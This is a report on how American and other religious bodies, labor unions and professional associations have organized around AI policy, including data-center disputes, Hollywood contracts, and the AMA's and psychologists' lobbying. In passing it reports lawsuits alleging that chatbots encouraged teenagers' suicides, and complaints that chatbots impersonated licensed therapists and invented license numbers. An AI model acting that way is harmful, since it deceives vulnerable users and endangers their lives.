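No national religious body has clearly reached level 4 on AI. To keep their tax exemption, US churches may not support candidates, but they may sue and, within limits, campaign on ballot measures.

The early texts made few demands. Two companies that sell AI accepted the Rome Call's principles, such as transparency, inclusion and impartiality. The Southern Baptist Convention's *On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies* called on civic, industry and government leaders to use and regulate AI with "the utmost care and discernment", but did not back a particular law. The committee that drafted the resolution had argued about whether it was time for one at all (Baptist Press, 2023).

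Southern Baptists had been addressing AI for more than three years when the release of ChatGPT made the subject urgent. In 2019 their policy office led an evangelical statement of principles on AI, which about 65 leaders initially endorsed, according to Christianity Today (2019). The 2023 resolution cites that statement, and the same office was still doing most of the denomination's work on AI.

### Who organized the letter to Trump

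Two ministers, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, sent President Trump an open letter in May 2025. In the text, included in the Future of Life Institute's *Christianity in the Age of AI* (2025), the signers opposed "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". Their main request was only for an advisory council that would include people of faith, and they insisted that America must win the AI race. One signer, Doug Clay, led the Assemblies of God, a large Pentecostal denomination. Others gave no religious office, and one signed as "Christian and father".

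Perrigo reported in *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate* that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the dangers of advanced AI, had passed the letter to journalists. The institute also co-sponsored the Vatican meeting that Leo XIV addressed on October 30, 2026. Its role resembles Jeremy Rifkin's in the genetics appeals, so a forecaster should not count the letter and the Vatican meeting as independent signs of religious concern. But the institute can't have created the Vatican's interest, since the Rome Call came five years before the letter.

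### Preemption

The fight over preemption drew in a wider range of religious leaders. On June 23, 2025, the Logos & Sofia coalition (2025), a working group of faith leaders, urged congressional leaders to remove the bar on state AI laws from the Republican tax and spending bill. The signers included the president of the National Association of Evangelicals, the heads of Mormon Women for Ethical Government and an imam at Duke University. They argued that people close to a community are often best placed to judge its needs, and they objected to a plan to withhold federal broadband money from states that kept their AI laws.

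The evangelical association put the letter on its website with a link for members who wanted to write to Congress. This is about the least a national body can do to reach level 3, but it came more than a year before the Catholic bishops' visits. Eight days after the letter, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Governors and state attorneys general of both parties had also opposed it, so the religious leaders deserve little of the credit.

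When preemption returned in November 2025, religious leaders wrote again, this time with 19 rabbis among them. In June 2026, All Saints Episcopal Church in Pasadena, California, published a form letter on the issue, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for members to send to their representative and senators. The evangelical association, Reform and Conservative rabbis and an Episcopal parish have very different politics, so their agreement supports Leicht's point that people unite easily against preemption.

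### Jewish, Muslim and other bodies

Judaism and Islam have no equivalent of a pope or a bishops' conference, and most Jewish and Muslim signatories of the preemption letters were individual clergy or small groups. More formal work has dealt with religious law and ethics. In June 2019 the law committee of Conservative Judaism approved a ruling by Rabbi Daniel Nevins on AI and autonomous machines, which addresses questions such as who is responsible for the harm they do. Jewish and Muslim representatives joined the Rome Call in January 2023, and leaders of Asian religions, including Buddhists, joined it at Hiroshima in July 2024. These acts are at level 2 or below.

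Several churches have written rules for their own use of AI. The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints published its principles in March 2024. Austria's Catholic bishops decided in November 2026 that AI may have only a supporting role in the sacraments, preaching and pastoral care, according to Spirit FM's *Austrian bishops adopt first rules for AI in the Church*. These rules fall outside the five-level scale because they don't try to change public policy. Writing them takes work and may use staff time that a campaign would need.

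### Whether the encyclical changed anything

The strongest evidence comes from the American bishops. On September 16, 2026, their Administrative Committee met technology companies, created a task force on AI under Bishop Oscar Cantú of San José, and sent over a dozen bishops to Congress. The USCCB's *U.S. Bishops’ Administrative Committee Establishes a Task Force on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents these actions as a response to the pope's appeal. It lists a chairman for the task force but no budget or staff.

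The encyclical was not the only possible cause of the bishops' lobbying. They also mentioned "recent events", and warnings that AI might kill everyone had filled the news in early September. No other large constituency came as close to responding to those warnings. But the bishops were in Washington for a committee meeting, and *In AI guardrails push, US bishops advocate for Kids Online Safety Act* (Scanlon, 2026) quotes Archbishop Alexander Sample of Portland as saying that they "just took the opportunity" to visit. Lawmakers were about to leave until after the November elections, so no vote could follow soon. This suggests that the bishops did not time their visit to the congressional calendar.

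The bishops increased their effort on AI more than they changed their views. In June 2026 The Tablet, a Catholic newspaper, referred readers to the chairmen's 2025 letter for the bishops' position. That letter already covered work, children, health care, schools, weapons and energy. The encyclical seems to have moved AI up the bishops' list of priorities and given them a reason to go in person.

In November the full conference approved new investment guidelines, which other Catholic institutions also use. Stanley (2026), in *US Catholic bishops' new AI task force urges regulation and worker protections*, reports that the conference will not invest in companies whose AI technologies "fail to safeguard the dignity of the human person". The guidelines affect where money is invested, but the wording is so broad that a fund manager could exclude every AI company or none, so the first sale of shares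 would be stronger evidence of mobilization than the vote. Cantú also told the bishops that the task force would help lobby for "clear guardrails", educate bishops and work with Catholic universities, according to Stanley and to Catholic World Report's *U.S. bishops hear update on Church’s efforts to address AI* (2026).

The Catholic campaign against abortion shows how much further this could go. In November 1975, almost three years after *Roe v. Wade*, the bishops adopted a plan for anti-abortion groups in every congressional district. They have announced no similar plan on AI, but *Magnifica Humanitas* is only six months old.

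Outside the United States the effect is harder to see. The bishops of the European Union addressed a declaration to the EU and its member states in October 2026, as ICN's *EU Bishops issue declaration on Artificial Intelligence* reported. A Vatican department has offered parishes a proposal for using the encyclical, but that doesn't show that any parish adopted it. In Catholic Standard's *'A tool in human hands'*, four American bishops described learning from their parishes more than informing them. Cardinal Blase Cupich of Chicago described teachers afraid that students would stop thinking for themselves and residents worried about nearby data centers. None of the four described a parish campaign.

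### The issue most likely to start a campaign

Among the subjects religious leaders raise, child protection has come closest to a campaign. It is the only one on which the American bishops named a bill when they went to Congress. That bill, the Kids Online Safety Act, would require online platforms to take reasonable steps against certain harms to minors. The Logos & Sofia signers put children first in their list of what federal law should protect, and under the bishops' new investment guidelines, the conference is to press companies on online exploitation.

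Under the entry rule, children's safety combines a high expected effect with little risk of division. The Senate passed a version of the bill 91 to 3 in July 2024, but it never reached a vote in the full House, so a little more pressure could matter. Few churchgoers would leave their church over the issue. It also has known victims. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their teenage son Adam to kill himself. They testified before a Senate subcommittee with Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son died after similar conversations with a chatbot.

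But the bill is mainly about online platforms, and a church could campaign for it for years without taking a position on how companies build AI. If it passed, the bishops would have less reason to keep lobbying.

Concern for workers has deep roots in Catholic teaching, and bishops hear workers' concerns directly. Archbishop Sample described a laid-off accountant who blamed AI for part of his trouble finding another job. Cupich said that until AI creates new jobs, "some mechanism" would have to support the people it displaces. Catholic employers and workers might disagree once a proposal specified a sponsor, a cost and who would pay. The task force has promised to monitor AI's effects on labor and speak up for workers, which is vaguer than its position on children.

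The 2025 letter included requests for human control of weapons and limits on autonomous systems, according to Jersey Catholic's *AI FUTURESCAPE*. The Pentagon makes most of these decisions, often in secret, so churches have few hearings to attend and no local votes to contest.

The claim that a machine could be a person touches doctrine most directly. Leo XIV told the October meeting that machines are tools and should not have legal status, according to the Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race* (2026). Southern Baptists, who share few of his views on Church authority, also hold that human worth does not depend on what a person can do. Agreement is so wide that the churches have no opponent on this issue. Idaho and Utah have already barred legal personhood for AI, and no major party proposes granting it. A serious court case or bill that sought legal status for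 an AI system would give churches an opponent and a date to organize around. They could respond to it faster than to job losses because they already have a settled position on personhood.

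## Labor unions and AI

Churches can oppose legal rights for chatbots with little risk of dividing their members, because almost no churchgoer would gain from those rights. Labor unions are more deeply divided over AI, because many members fear losing their jobs to it while tens of thousands of others work on the data centers that run it. Unlike churches, unions also have contracts that expire on dates known years ahead, and they have the most power to win new terms as those dates approach.

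### Bargaining and politics

An American union can seek rules on AI by bargaining with an employer or by lobbying for laws. Federal law requires private employers to negotiate pay, hours and working conditions with the union that represents their workers, who may strike if they dislike the offer. But a contract binds only the employers who sign it, and few workers have one. In 2025, about 11% of construction workers and 5.9% of other private-sector workers belonged to unions, according to Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026). A law can protect everyone, but the union that lobbies for it pays for a benefit that goes mostly to nonmembers. Olson's free-rider problem therefore gives union leaders a reason to try bargaining first.

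Most union contracts prohibit strikes while they are in force. A union that becomes alarmed about AI one year into a four-year contract may therefore have to wait three years before it can strike over it. Before a contract expires, the side that wants changes must give 60 days' notice and inform federal mediators. The expiry date shows when a dispute is possible, and the union's list of demands, if it publishes one, shows whether AI is likely to be part of it.

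### The Hollywood strikes of 2023

The Writers Guild of America (WGA) contract with the film and television studios ran until May 1, 2023. ChatGPT came out five months earlier, when the guild was about to start negotiating, as Henerson (2026) recalled in the guild's magazine. AI was on the guild's published list of demands before the talks, according to White's *WGA Sets Its Pattern Of Demands For Looming Contract Talks*.

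When the talks failed, the WGA published a summary of both sides' positions. The studios had rejected its demands on AI and offered annual meetings to discuss new technology. The writers went on strike the next day. LAist reported that by August the studios were offering to protect writers' pay and credit when a script used AI material. The strike ended in late September after 148 days. The table compares the writers' demands with the terms in the WGA's *Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for members.

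| Issue | Writers' demand, May 2023 | 2023 contract | 2026 contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as a writer | AI may not write or rewrite scripts | AI text doesn't count as a writer's work, and companies can't make writers use AI | Same |
| AI text as a starting point | Companies may not use it as source material | Companies may use it but must disclose it, and it can't reduce a writer's pay or credit | Same |
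| Training AI on scripts | Banned | No ban, but the guild may argue that other law forbids it | Companies must tell the guild if they license scripts to train a commercial system |

The writers won most of what they wanted on pay and credit, but they did not win a ban on AI-generated text or AI training. The strike was probably a large part of the reason for these gains, since the studios had offered only meetings as of the day before it began. It is weaker evidence that a union would strike over AI alone, because the writers were also fighting over pay and staffing. Akin Gump's *AI Concerns of WGA and SAG-AFTRA*, a law firm's summary, called AI one major factor.

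The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, struck from July to November 2023 after its contract ran out. It won rules requiring consent and payment when a studio makes a digital replica of a performer.

The timing of the writers' strike depended partly on luck. If ChatGPT had come out in the summer of 2023, after writers had settled without a strike, they would have had no contract to strike over until 2026. A forecaster who knew the contract's expiry date and the list of demands could have predicted the likely week of the strike about two months ahead. No one could have done so in mid-2022 because ChatGPT had not been released, even though the expiry date was public.

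### What later contracts did

Business professor Tom Davenport told Fortune (2023) that he hoped the writers' deal would be a model for other creative industries. Performers carried the idea into advertising when SAG-AFTRA members ratified a 2025 contract with advertisers that had detailed rules on consent and payment for AI.

Neither Hollywood union went on strike in 2026. The writers' summary of their new contract describes their health fund as a key focus of the talks. They won at least $321 million in additional funding for it, while the only new term on AI gave them notice of licensing for training and a right to request a discussion. The WGA (2026) announced that about 90% of voters approved the contract. AI was probably no less important to writers than in 2023, but health costs had become more urgent.

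The actors got somewhat more on AI. Studios said they did not intend to use a performer generated entirely by AI in a human role unless it added "significant additional value", according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan*. They also agreed not to replace striking actors with digital replicas, which protects the union's ability to strike next time. The deal passed with more than 90% of the vote, but only about 19% of eligible members voted, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (2026).

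Both contracts last four years instead of the usual three. The writers' contract expires on May 1, 2030, and the actors' contract expires that summer. Neither union is likely to strike the studios over AI before its contract expires, however fast the technology improves. In October 2026 the writers' western branch joined two court briefs in the dispute over AI training, supporting the *New York Times* in its lawsuit against Microsoft and OpenAI. That is close to level 4, though the guild is supporting someone else's lawsuit.

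### Why the building trades want data centers

Members of the Hollywood unions mostly want the same thing from AI rules, unlike members of the American labor movement as a whole. The main explanation in *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) is that construction workers gain from the same industry that threatens other union members.

Data center construction hit a record $6.5 billion in July 2026 and accounted for all of that month's growth in nonresidential construction spending. By October, data center spending had reached an annual rate of $105.2 billion, or almost $8.8 billion a month, 93.9% more than a year earlier, according to *Data center boom stays red-hot* (Peck, 2026). Other private nonresidential construction shrank by nearly 8% in the year to June.

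Some local unions depend heavily on data centers for work. Members of Local 26 of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW), in and around Washington, D.C., do close to half their work at data centers, according to Hsu (2026), in *Union electricians welcome data center boom*. A fourth-year apprentice there earns $43 an hour, and the one Hsu interviewed had just gone up to 60 hours a week. Levy (2026), in *Unionized workers form alliance with rich tech giants on AI data centers*, reported that a boilermakers' local in southwestern Pennsylvania that had recruited no apprentices for four years was assembling a class of more than 200 to build power plants.

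The unions' share of data center construction work is uncertain. The plumbers' union told Levy that, based on an internal survey, its members were on over 90% of data center projects. A contractors' association estimated that about one-third of the labor was union. Both could be true, since a project with union plumbers may use nonunion carpenters. Even one-third is about three times the union share of all construction workers, so the unions have reason to protect this market in particular.

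Mark McManus, the plumbers' president, also gave a reason unrelated to pay. He said the data centers "would still be getting built" if his union refused the work. The argument that a refusal would have little effect is most convincing where nonunion contractors are plentiful. It is less convincing in northern Virginia, where Local 26 says that union members build 97% of data centers and a refusal could cause long delays.

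### Agreements with AI companies

North America's Building Trades Unions, a federation of 14 construction unions, announced a training partnership with OpenAI in March 2026 and, the next month, a labor agreement for an Oracle and OpenAI data center in Michigan. Google gave $10 million to a union-backed program for training electricians. In return the companies get skilled workers and political help. Union representatives have spoken in favor of data centers at town meetings where nobody else would, and have lobbied against a moratorium in Maine and against ending a tax exemption in Virginia.

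The American Federation of Teachers, which has nearly 2 million members, works with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to run an academy that trains schoolteachers to use AI. The union's president, Randi Weingarten, appeared beside Senator Bernie Sanders when he called for a moratorium on data centers, but told reporters that the union did not support one and was deferring to the AFL-CIO, the main union federation. The academy may make her more reluctant to confront the companies, but deference to the AFL-CIO explains her position about as well. The American Association of University Professors, an affiliate of her union, endorsed the moratorium anyway.

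Mills Rodrigo suggests that retirement savings also weaken opposition, because more working-class Americans than ever own stock and AI companies have pushed up the market. That could make union leaders cautious about opposing the industry in general, but it is unlikely to decide a vote on one data center.

### The dispute between electricians and office workers

In March 2026 Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to stop data center construction until Congress passed safeguards on AI. About half a dozen union leaders joined Sanders at an event in April, but only the leaders of the nurses' and flight attendants' unions said explicitly that they wanted a slowdown. National Nurses United formally endorsed the bill. Bloomberg Law reported in June that the flight attendants' union had not, but *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* (Arria, 2026)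 listed it among the bill's supporters in August. Anyone scoring a forecast about that union would have to determine which report was right.

The electricians' union, the IBEW, responded in May by sending its roughly 900,000 members a memo urging them to lobby Congress against any ban, and offered a toolkit for doing so. IBEW's *'Essential to the Future of AI'* (2026) quoted its legislative director as saying that its principles on data centers had drawn the most responses the union had ever received from Congress. These efforts are clearly level 3. Some construction unions also threatened to withhold campaign support from politicians who opposed projects, according to Business Report's *Data centers face backlash, but unions are fighting for the jobs*. Carrying out that threat would approach level 4.

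The argument became public in August, when Don Slaiman, the political coordinator of Local 26, wrote in the *New York Times* that people who enjoy streaming films, banking online or talking to chatbots should support the data centers that make these possible. Three weeks later Tyler Turner, president of the Office and Professional Employees International Union (OPEIU), replied in the *Guardian* that labor should unite against data centers because of the technology they serve.

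Slaiman and Turner were partly describing different data centers. Most of those that Local 26 has built are for cloud storage, banking and streaming, which supports Slaiman. But its next big project, a $100 billion investment in southern Virginia, is for AI, so Turner's objection is stronger for future work than for past work. Turner's position also requires electricians to give up wages now to protect other people's jobs later. He has nothing of equal value to offer them, and the AFL-CIO can't order an affiliate to refuse work.

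Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) proposed a compromise in which building trades unions would use public hostility to data centers to demand job protection and a share of AI companies' profits. The unions have moved partway toward this, since they want builders to pay for their own power and water. Law360's *Coalition Shows Tension In Union Response To Data Centers* reported that building trades unions and businesses formed a coalition in October to seek "common-sense" rules. Choosing businesses as partners suggests that the unions mainly want to keep building.

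Neither side of the labor movement could claim the industry's defeats in November's local ballot measures, because neighbors had organized most of the campaigns.

### The AFL-CIO's resolution

The AFL-CIO, which has 65 unions and about 15 million workers, needed a position they could all accept at its June 2026 convention in Minneapolis. The AFL-CIO's *Resolution 7* (2026) attacked "Big Tech billionaires", promised a broad campaign and called for laws in every state to protect people from harm by AI. It set out eight principles, including bargaining rights, copyright protection and better training. On data centers, it demanded union labor at every stage and asked owners to pay their fair share of energy, water and taxes, but it did not mention a moratorium.

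The resolution passed easily and gave almost every union something, including copyright for performers, apprenticeships for electricians and limits on automated decisions for public employees. It did not answer the one question that divided them, whether to support a moratorium on data centers. Sara Nelson, the flight attendants' president, said the text fell short and wanted all the unions in one room. Chrissy Lynch, who leads the federation in Massachusetts, opposed the moratorium and told Axios (*Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections*, 2026) that data centers can be built responsibly.

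The resolution is at level 2 on the five-level scale, with a promise of level 3. The promise has some substance because it includes expanding a program that trains state and local union bodies in AI policy. But the federation did not publish a budget with it. According to Fortune (2026), the federation's president, Liz Shuler, argued that same month that companies should see unions as partners in AI. The federation's next regular convention is in 2030, though its executive council can change course sooner.

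### Where unions have fought for AI laws

The claim that labor isn't leading is most accurate for data centers. Unions have done much more on workplace rules, where construction unions and office unions rarely conflict.

Their longest campaign concerns driverless trucks. The Teamsters' 2023 bill to require human operators in them passed the California legislature by a wide margin, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and he vetoed a second version in 2024. In 2025 he vetoed a bill sponsored by the state's labor federation to stop employers from relying only on automated systems when they discipline or fire people. Newsom, a Democrat with presidential ambitions, was evidently willing to disappoint unions three years in a row. When Newsom issued an executive order on AI in 2026, Lynch said it offered "just more research".

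Unions have had more success when the government is the employer. New York passed a law in December 2024 that restricts how state agencies use automated decision systems and protects state workers from losing their jobs to them. Public employees' unions can press their case directly with legislators, who are in effect their members' management, and no construction union stands to lose from such a law.

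AFSCME, the largest public employees' union, passed resolutions on data centers and on AI in the workplace at its August 2026 convention. The data center resolution focused on water use, which matters to AFSCME members who run city water systems.

Unions have also started to produce detailed proposals for federal policy. On November 30, 2026, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the Economic Policy Institute (a research group close to labor), and two other groups published the second in a series of policy briefs. The first covered unemployment insurance. The second, *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, argued that contracts have already limited surveillance and protected jobs, so Congress should make bargaining easier through measures such as the PRO Act.

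The House passed the PRO Act in 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the Senate never voted on it. Critics can fairly say that unions are attaching AI to something they already wanted. But it helps that unions already agree on the bill and have lobbyists working on it. If Congress doesn't pass it, relying on collective bargaining leaves most workers without protection, because most have no union.

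### Germany and Australia

Employees in Germany can elect a works council, which is legally separate from a union but often includes union members. An employer needs the council's consent to introduce technology that can monitor workers' behavior or performance, and a conciliation board decides if they can't agree. Since 2021, employers have also had to pay for an outside expert when the council needs to assess an AI system.

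These rights apply whenever a company buys a system, so German disputes don't have to wait for a contract to expire. The disputes are also harder to forecast, because they occur in thousands of workplaces on dates set by employers. The rights have gaps. In January 2024 a labor court in Hamburg ruled that a company could let staff use ChatGPT despite its works council's objections, partly because employees used private accounts that the company couldn't monitor. A country that settles so many disputes inside companies may have fewer national campaigns over AI at work, though no one has measured this.

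In Australia, SA Unions' *Guardrails needed to protect workers during AI and data centre boom* (2026) announced a single policy on AI and data centers on August 25, the day before the prime minister and state premiers were due to discuss both. A Senate inquiry was under way, and South Australia had announced a royal commission, a formal public investigation, on AI. The unions published when governments were about to decide, which fits the demand-side account. The AFL-CIO also put AI and data centers in one resolution by leaving out the moratorium, so the Australian unions' unity is less distinctive than it looks.

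According to the TUC, the British union federation, staff at Google DeepMind's London office voted to unionize, partly because they didn't want their work to support authoritarianism. Union recognition would let them bargain collectively, an option that the researchers who left OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 did not have.

### The entry rule for two unions

The entry rule weighs a campaign's expected gains against its cost and the members it would drive away. It gives different results for the IBEW and OPEIU, even though their members have a similar amount at stake. The calculation below applies the rule to an IBEW lobbying campaign against the national moratorium and an OPEIU campaign in favor of it. Several of the inputs are guesses.

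The IBEW estimates that electrical contractors receive at least 45% of a data center's construction costs, or about $47 billion a year at October's annual spending rate of $105.2 billion. If one-third of the labor is union and pay and benefits are 30% of what the contractors receive, union electricians earn about $4.7 billion a year from this work. If they could replace half of that with other jobs, a one-year construction ban would cost them about $2.4 billion.

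OPEIU has roughly 100,000 members. If they earn $60,000 each, their pay totals $6 billion a year. If AI eliminated one job in ten and half of those workers found equally good work, members would lose $300 million a year in pay.

| | IBEW, against the ban | OPEIU, for the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Stake | $2.4 billion | $300 million |
| Stake per member | About $2,600 | $3,000 |
| Change in the chance of a ban | 1 percentage point | 0.1 percentage points |
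| Share of the stake the ban would affect | All | One-fifth |
| Expected gain | $24 million | $60,000 |
| Campaign cost plus division | $6 million | $1 million |
| Result | Enters | Stays out |

The office workers have slightly more at stake per person, but their campaign fails the test by a wide margin. They would be pushing a bill that has little support in Congress and that other unions oppose, and a ban on new buildings wouldn't stop employers from buying software that already runs in existing ones. The IBEW's result is less secure than it looks in the table. If its leaders count members' gains at a quarter of their value, the expected gain falls to about $6 million, which only covers the costs, and the result would then depend on dues from new apprentices.

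Bargaining looks much better for OPEIU. Suppose it negotiates for 2,000 office workers who face the same risk, so that $6 million a year in pay is at stake. A 20% chance of winning full job protection is worth $1.2 million a year, and the union is paying its negotiators anyway. On these figures, OPEIU is more likely to act through its next expiring contract than through Congress.

Four events could change these answers.

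Layoffs among OPEIU's members would raise the stake but also cut the dues that pay for a campaign. If the stake in the table tripled, the expected gain from lobbying would still be only $180,000. Layoffs would matter more if they changed the odds in Congress, but that would require job losses far beyond one union. Layoffs would also strengthen the union's case in its next contract talks.

**The end of the building boom.** An economist for a contractors' association told Peck that approved projects should keep spending high for the next few quarters. If spending then fell by half, the IBEW's expected gain would drop to about $12 million, still above its costs. Retirements would offset some of the lost work, since about 20,000 electricians are likely to retire each year, according to a March 2026 Fortune article. Electricians with less data center work would have less reason to oppose limits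 on construction, but that alone wouldn't give them a reason to campaign against AI. The larger effect might be inside the AFL-CIO, where the office and nurses' unions would meet less resistance.

**A rank-and-file revolt.** *Some Electricians Think Building Data Centers Is for Sellouts* describes electricians who object to the work. For now they can usually take other jobs, so avoiding the work is easier than fighting their leaders over it. If 30,000 IBEW members, each paying $600 a year in dues, threatened to leave over the issue, division would cost the union $18 million and the expected gain would roughly equal the total cost. Those 30,000 would be only about 3% of the membership, but no revolt on that scale has appeared.

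A leadership election can change how a union weighs the same facts. In March 2023, members of the United Auto Workers elected Shawn Fain in their first direct vote for president. Six months later, when their contracts expired, the union struck all three big Detroit carmakers at once for the first time. Both the election and the expiry were scheduled in advance. If a challenger campaigned on AI and won shortly before a large contract expired, that would be a better reason to expect a strike than another union resolution.

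## Professional associations and AI

Most professional associations have no employer to bargain with, so they can't strike as a union can when its contract expires. Their power comes from influencing who may do a kind of work and how, often backed by state licensing law. AI matters most to them when it weakens that influence.

### Professions as rivals

In *The System of Professions* (1988), the sociologist Andrew Abbott described professions as competitors for jurisdiction, meaning recognized control over a kind of work. A new technology or law can weaken one profession's control, allowing another to take over that work. In the 19th century, for example, people took personal troubles to the clergy, who eventually lost most of that work to psychiatrists and psychotherapists.

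A profession can also lose work by making it too routine. A review of the book, also titled *The system of professions*, describes how cataloguing was once a librarian's specialist skill but passed to clerical staff after librarians reduced it to written rules. AI can similarly make work routine even when nobody has managed to write rules for it.

Abbott argues that professions differ from other occupations because their knowledge is abstract. *The professions as an object of study* (2008) quotes his point that beauticians can obtain licenses and real estate agents can write an ethics code, but only a profession can redefine its tasks when a rival appears.

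Abbott's account suggests that a profession will act when a tool or a law lets others do its work, and that it will act first through its own rules of practice. An association already controls those rules, so it can change them without a campaign and seldom loses members by doing so. Abbott did not make this prediction about AI, and according to the review, his theory has no formula for weighing its many factors. The theory may show where a contest will arise, but not when it will start or who will win.

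A profession's rules for its own members, like the churches' rules on AI, fall outside the five-level scale. If the prediction is right, a profession's first response to AI will often not count as mobilization.

### Doctors and nurses

The American Medical Association (AMA) adopted its first AI policy in June 2018, two months after federal regulators authorized a device that could screen for a diabetic eye disease without a doctor reading the images. *AMA passes first policy recommendations on augmented intelligence* describes broad advice on designing and using such tools. The AMA says "augmented" rather than "artificial" to emphasize that the software should assist doctors.

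Doctors first fought for a law when insurers began using software to review claims. The California Medical Association sponsored a 2024 state law that bars insurers from denying care as medically unnecessary based on AI alone and requires a licensed clinician to make the decision. This action reached level 3 almost six years after the AMA's first AI policy, though it came from a state association rather than the AMA itself.

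The American Medical Association (AMA) hardened its position in June 2026, when its delegates opposed using autonomous or semiautonomous AI as a substitute for physicians, according to Fierce Healthcare's *From Medicaid work requirement exemptions to AI safeguards in coverage*. In January, Utah had announced a pilot program in which an AI system renews some prescriptions. The same month, the Cicero Institute, a conservative policy group, posted a model bill called the AI Medical Services Act, which a resolution before the AMA cited. The AMA's shift fits Abbott's account well, since a state was starting to let software do doctors' work.

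The AMA has also written to three congressional caucuses asking Congress to regulate mental health chatbots (American Medical Association, *AMA urges Congress to strengthen safeguards for AI chatbots*). The letters are at level 2, close to level 3.

Doctors have mixed motives on AI policy. When software wrongly denies treatment, both the patient and the doctor who ordered it lose. The chief executive of the American Medical Association (AMA), John Whyte, said AI "cannot replace physician judgment", in Physicians Practice's *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight* (2026). That could be sound safety advice, and it would also protect doctors' income. The AMA does not object to doctors using AI themselves. It has adopted a policy to expand AI training for physicians, as Knowledgespeak's *AMA adopts new policy to expand AI literacy and strengthen training* reported. The British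 Medical Association made a similar distinction about genetic modification in 1999.

The American Nurses Association also began with its members' own conduct. In its December 2022 position statement (level 2), it holds nurses responsible for their decisions even when they use AI. In 2024 the company Hippocratic AI offered software for some nursing tasks at about $9 an hour. In 2025 Oregon barred AI systems from using titles such as "registered nurse". Nurses' unions have gone further than the association on AI.

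### Psychologists and chatbots

The American Psychological Association adopted a general policy on AI in August 2024. In October, Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI in Florida over her teenage son's death. By December, the association's chief executive, Arthur Evans, had cited her case in a letter to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency (Harris, 2025). He urged the agency to investigate whether chatbot companies were deceiving the public, according to Harrison Dupré's *American Psychological Association Urges FTC to Investigate AI Chatbots*.

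In February 2025 Evans made the case in person to an FTC panel. The Star's *Human therapists prepare for battle against AI pretenders* (2025) reports his warning that chatbots "masquerading" as therapists tend to reinforce a user's thinking where a therapist would challenge it. Appearing in person as well as writing to the agency puts the association at level 3. It reached that level six months after its first formal policy and four months after the lawsuit.

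Psychologists went to the government early because their association's ethics code binds only its members, which did not include Character.AI. The prediction that a profession starts with its own rules therefore applies when its members are the ones using a tool, but the profession has to turn to regulators or courts when outsiders are using it.

Three states passed laws within eight months of the letter.

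- Utah required mental health chatbots to disclose that they are not human and restricted what companies may do with users' data (March 2025).
- Nevada barred companies from offering AI as a provider of mental health care (June 2025).
- Illinois barred AI from conducting therapy, with fines of up to $10,000, but let licensed therapists use it for administrative work (August 2025).

The psychologists' letter probably did not cause all of these. Utah's law came only three months later, and the Illinois chapter of the National Association of Social Workers backed the Illinois law. In June 2025 the Consumer Federation of America (2025) and other groups also complained to the FTC and to every state's attorney general and licensing boards, alleging that chatbots on Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio had impersonated licensed therapists and invented license numbers. These groups had no profession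 of their own to protect, which makes it harder to dismiss the psychologists' warning as self-interest. The Illinois law did protect licensed therapists, though, because it let them use AI as a tool but barred others from using it to replace them.

### Lawyers

Lawyers have done the least to change public policy, although AI can draft contracts and answer legal questions. In 2019 the American Bar Association (ABA) urged courts and lawyers to address the ethical issues that AI raises (level 2). Its main response since then, a July 2024 ethics opinion, applies existing duties such as competence and confidentiality to lawyers who use generative AI. California's and Florida's bars had issued similar guidance months earlier.

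These opinions mostly responded to lawyers' own mistakes. In June 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for filing a brief that cited court cases ChatGPT had invented. The opinions protect clients and the courts more than lawyers' control over legal work, so they fit the second part of the prediction but not the first.

Lawyers had less need to campaign because every state already restricts legal practice by people without a license. In January 2023 the company DoNotPay dropped a plan for its software to coach a defendant in traffic court, after its founder said state bar officials had threatened to prosecute him. The company later paid the FTC $193,000 over its claims to offer a "robot lawyer". Lawyers have long objected to unqualified practice, and Abbott's book has a chapter on their complaints. A profession that already has a strong legal monopoly may stay dormant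 until a legislature tries to weaken that monopoly.

### Authors

Writers need no license and share no body of abstract knowledge, so Abbott might not have counted them as a profession. Their protection is copyright, which they can enforce only in court.

The Authors Guild, the main association of American book authors, began with its own rules. In March 2023 it added a clause to its model publishing contract that forbids using a book to train AI without the author's consent. In July it published an open letter to AI companies with more than 10,000 signatures, and on September 19 it and 17 authors sued OpenAI (level 4). Several authors had already sued on their own that summer, which showed the guild that members would support a case and that lawyers would take it.

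The Authors Guild mainly sought income for its members and was not trying to stop AI training altogether. In 2024 it partnered with Created by Humans, a company that helps authors license their books to AI developers. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, to settle a separate case that individual authors had brought over pirated copies. That settlement gives other rights holders a clear reason to sue.

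### Mathematicians in 2026

Mathematicians began with publication rules too. In 2023 the American Mathematical Society (AMS) adopted an international ethics committee's statement that an AI tool cannot be an author because it cannot take responsibility for the work (AMS, *Use of Artificial Intelligence*). By that October its president, Bryna Kra, had convened an advisory group on AI, according to The Scholarly Kitchen (2023). The Association for Computing Machinery, the largest computing society, also ruled out AI authors that year.

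In September 2025 about 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, historians and others met in Leiden, worried by the growing number of proofs that AI had written or helped to write. A working group that included Kra then spent eight months on the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026). The anthropologist Rodrigo Ochigame, a member of the group, called it "a long, arduous process" in Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*. Most of the declaration's advice is about mathematicians' own practice, such as disclosing their tools and taking responsibility for errors, but it also urges governments to regulate the AI industry and fund public computing.

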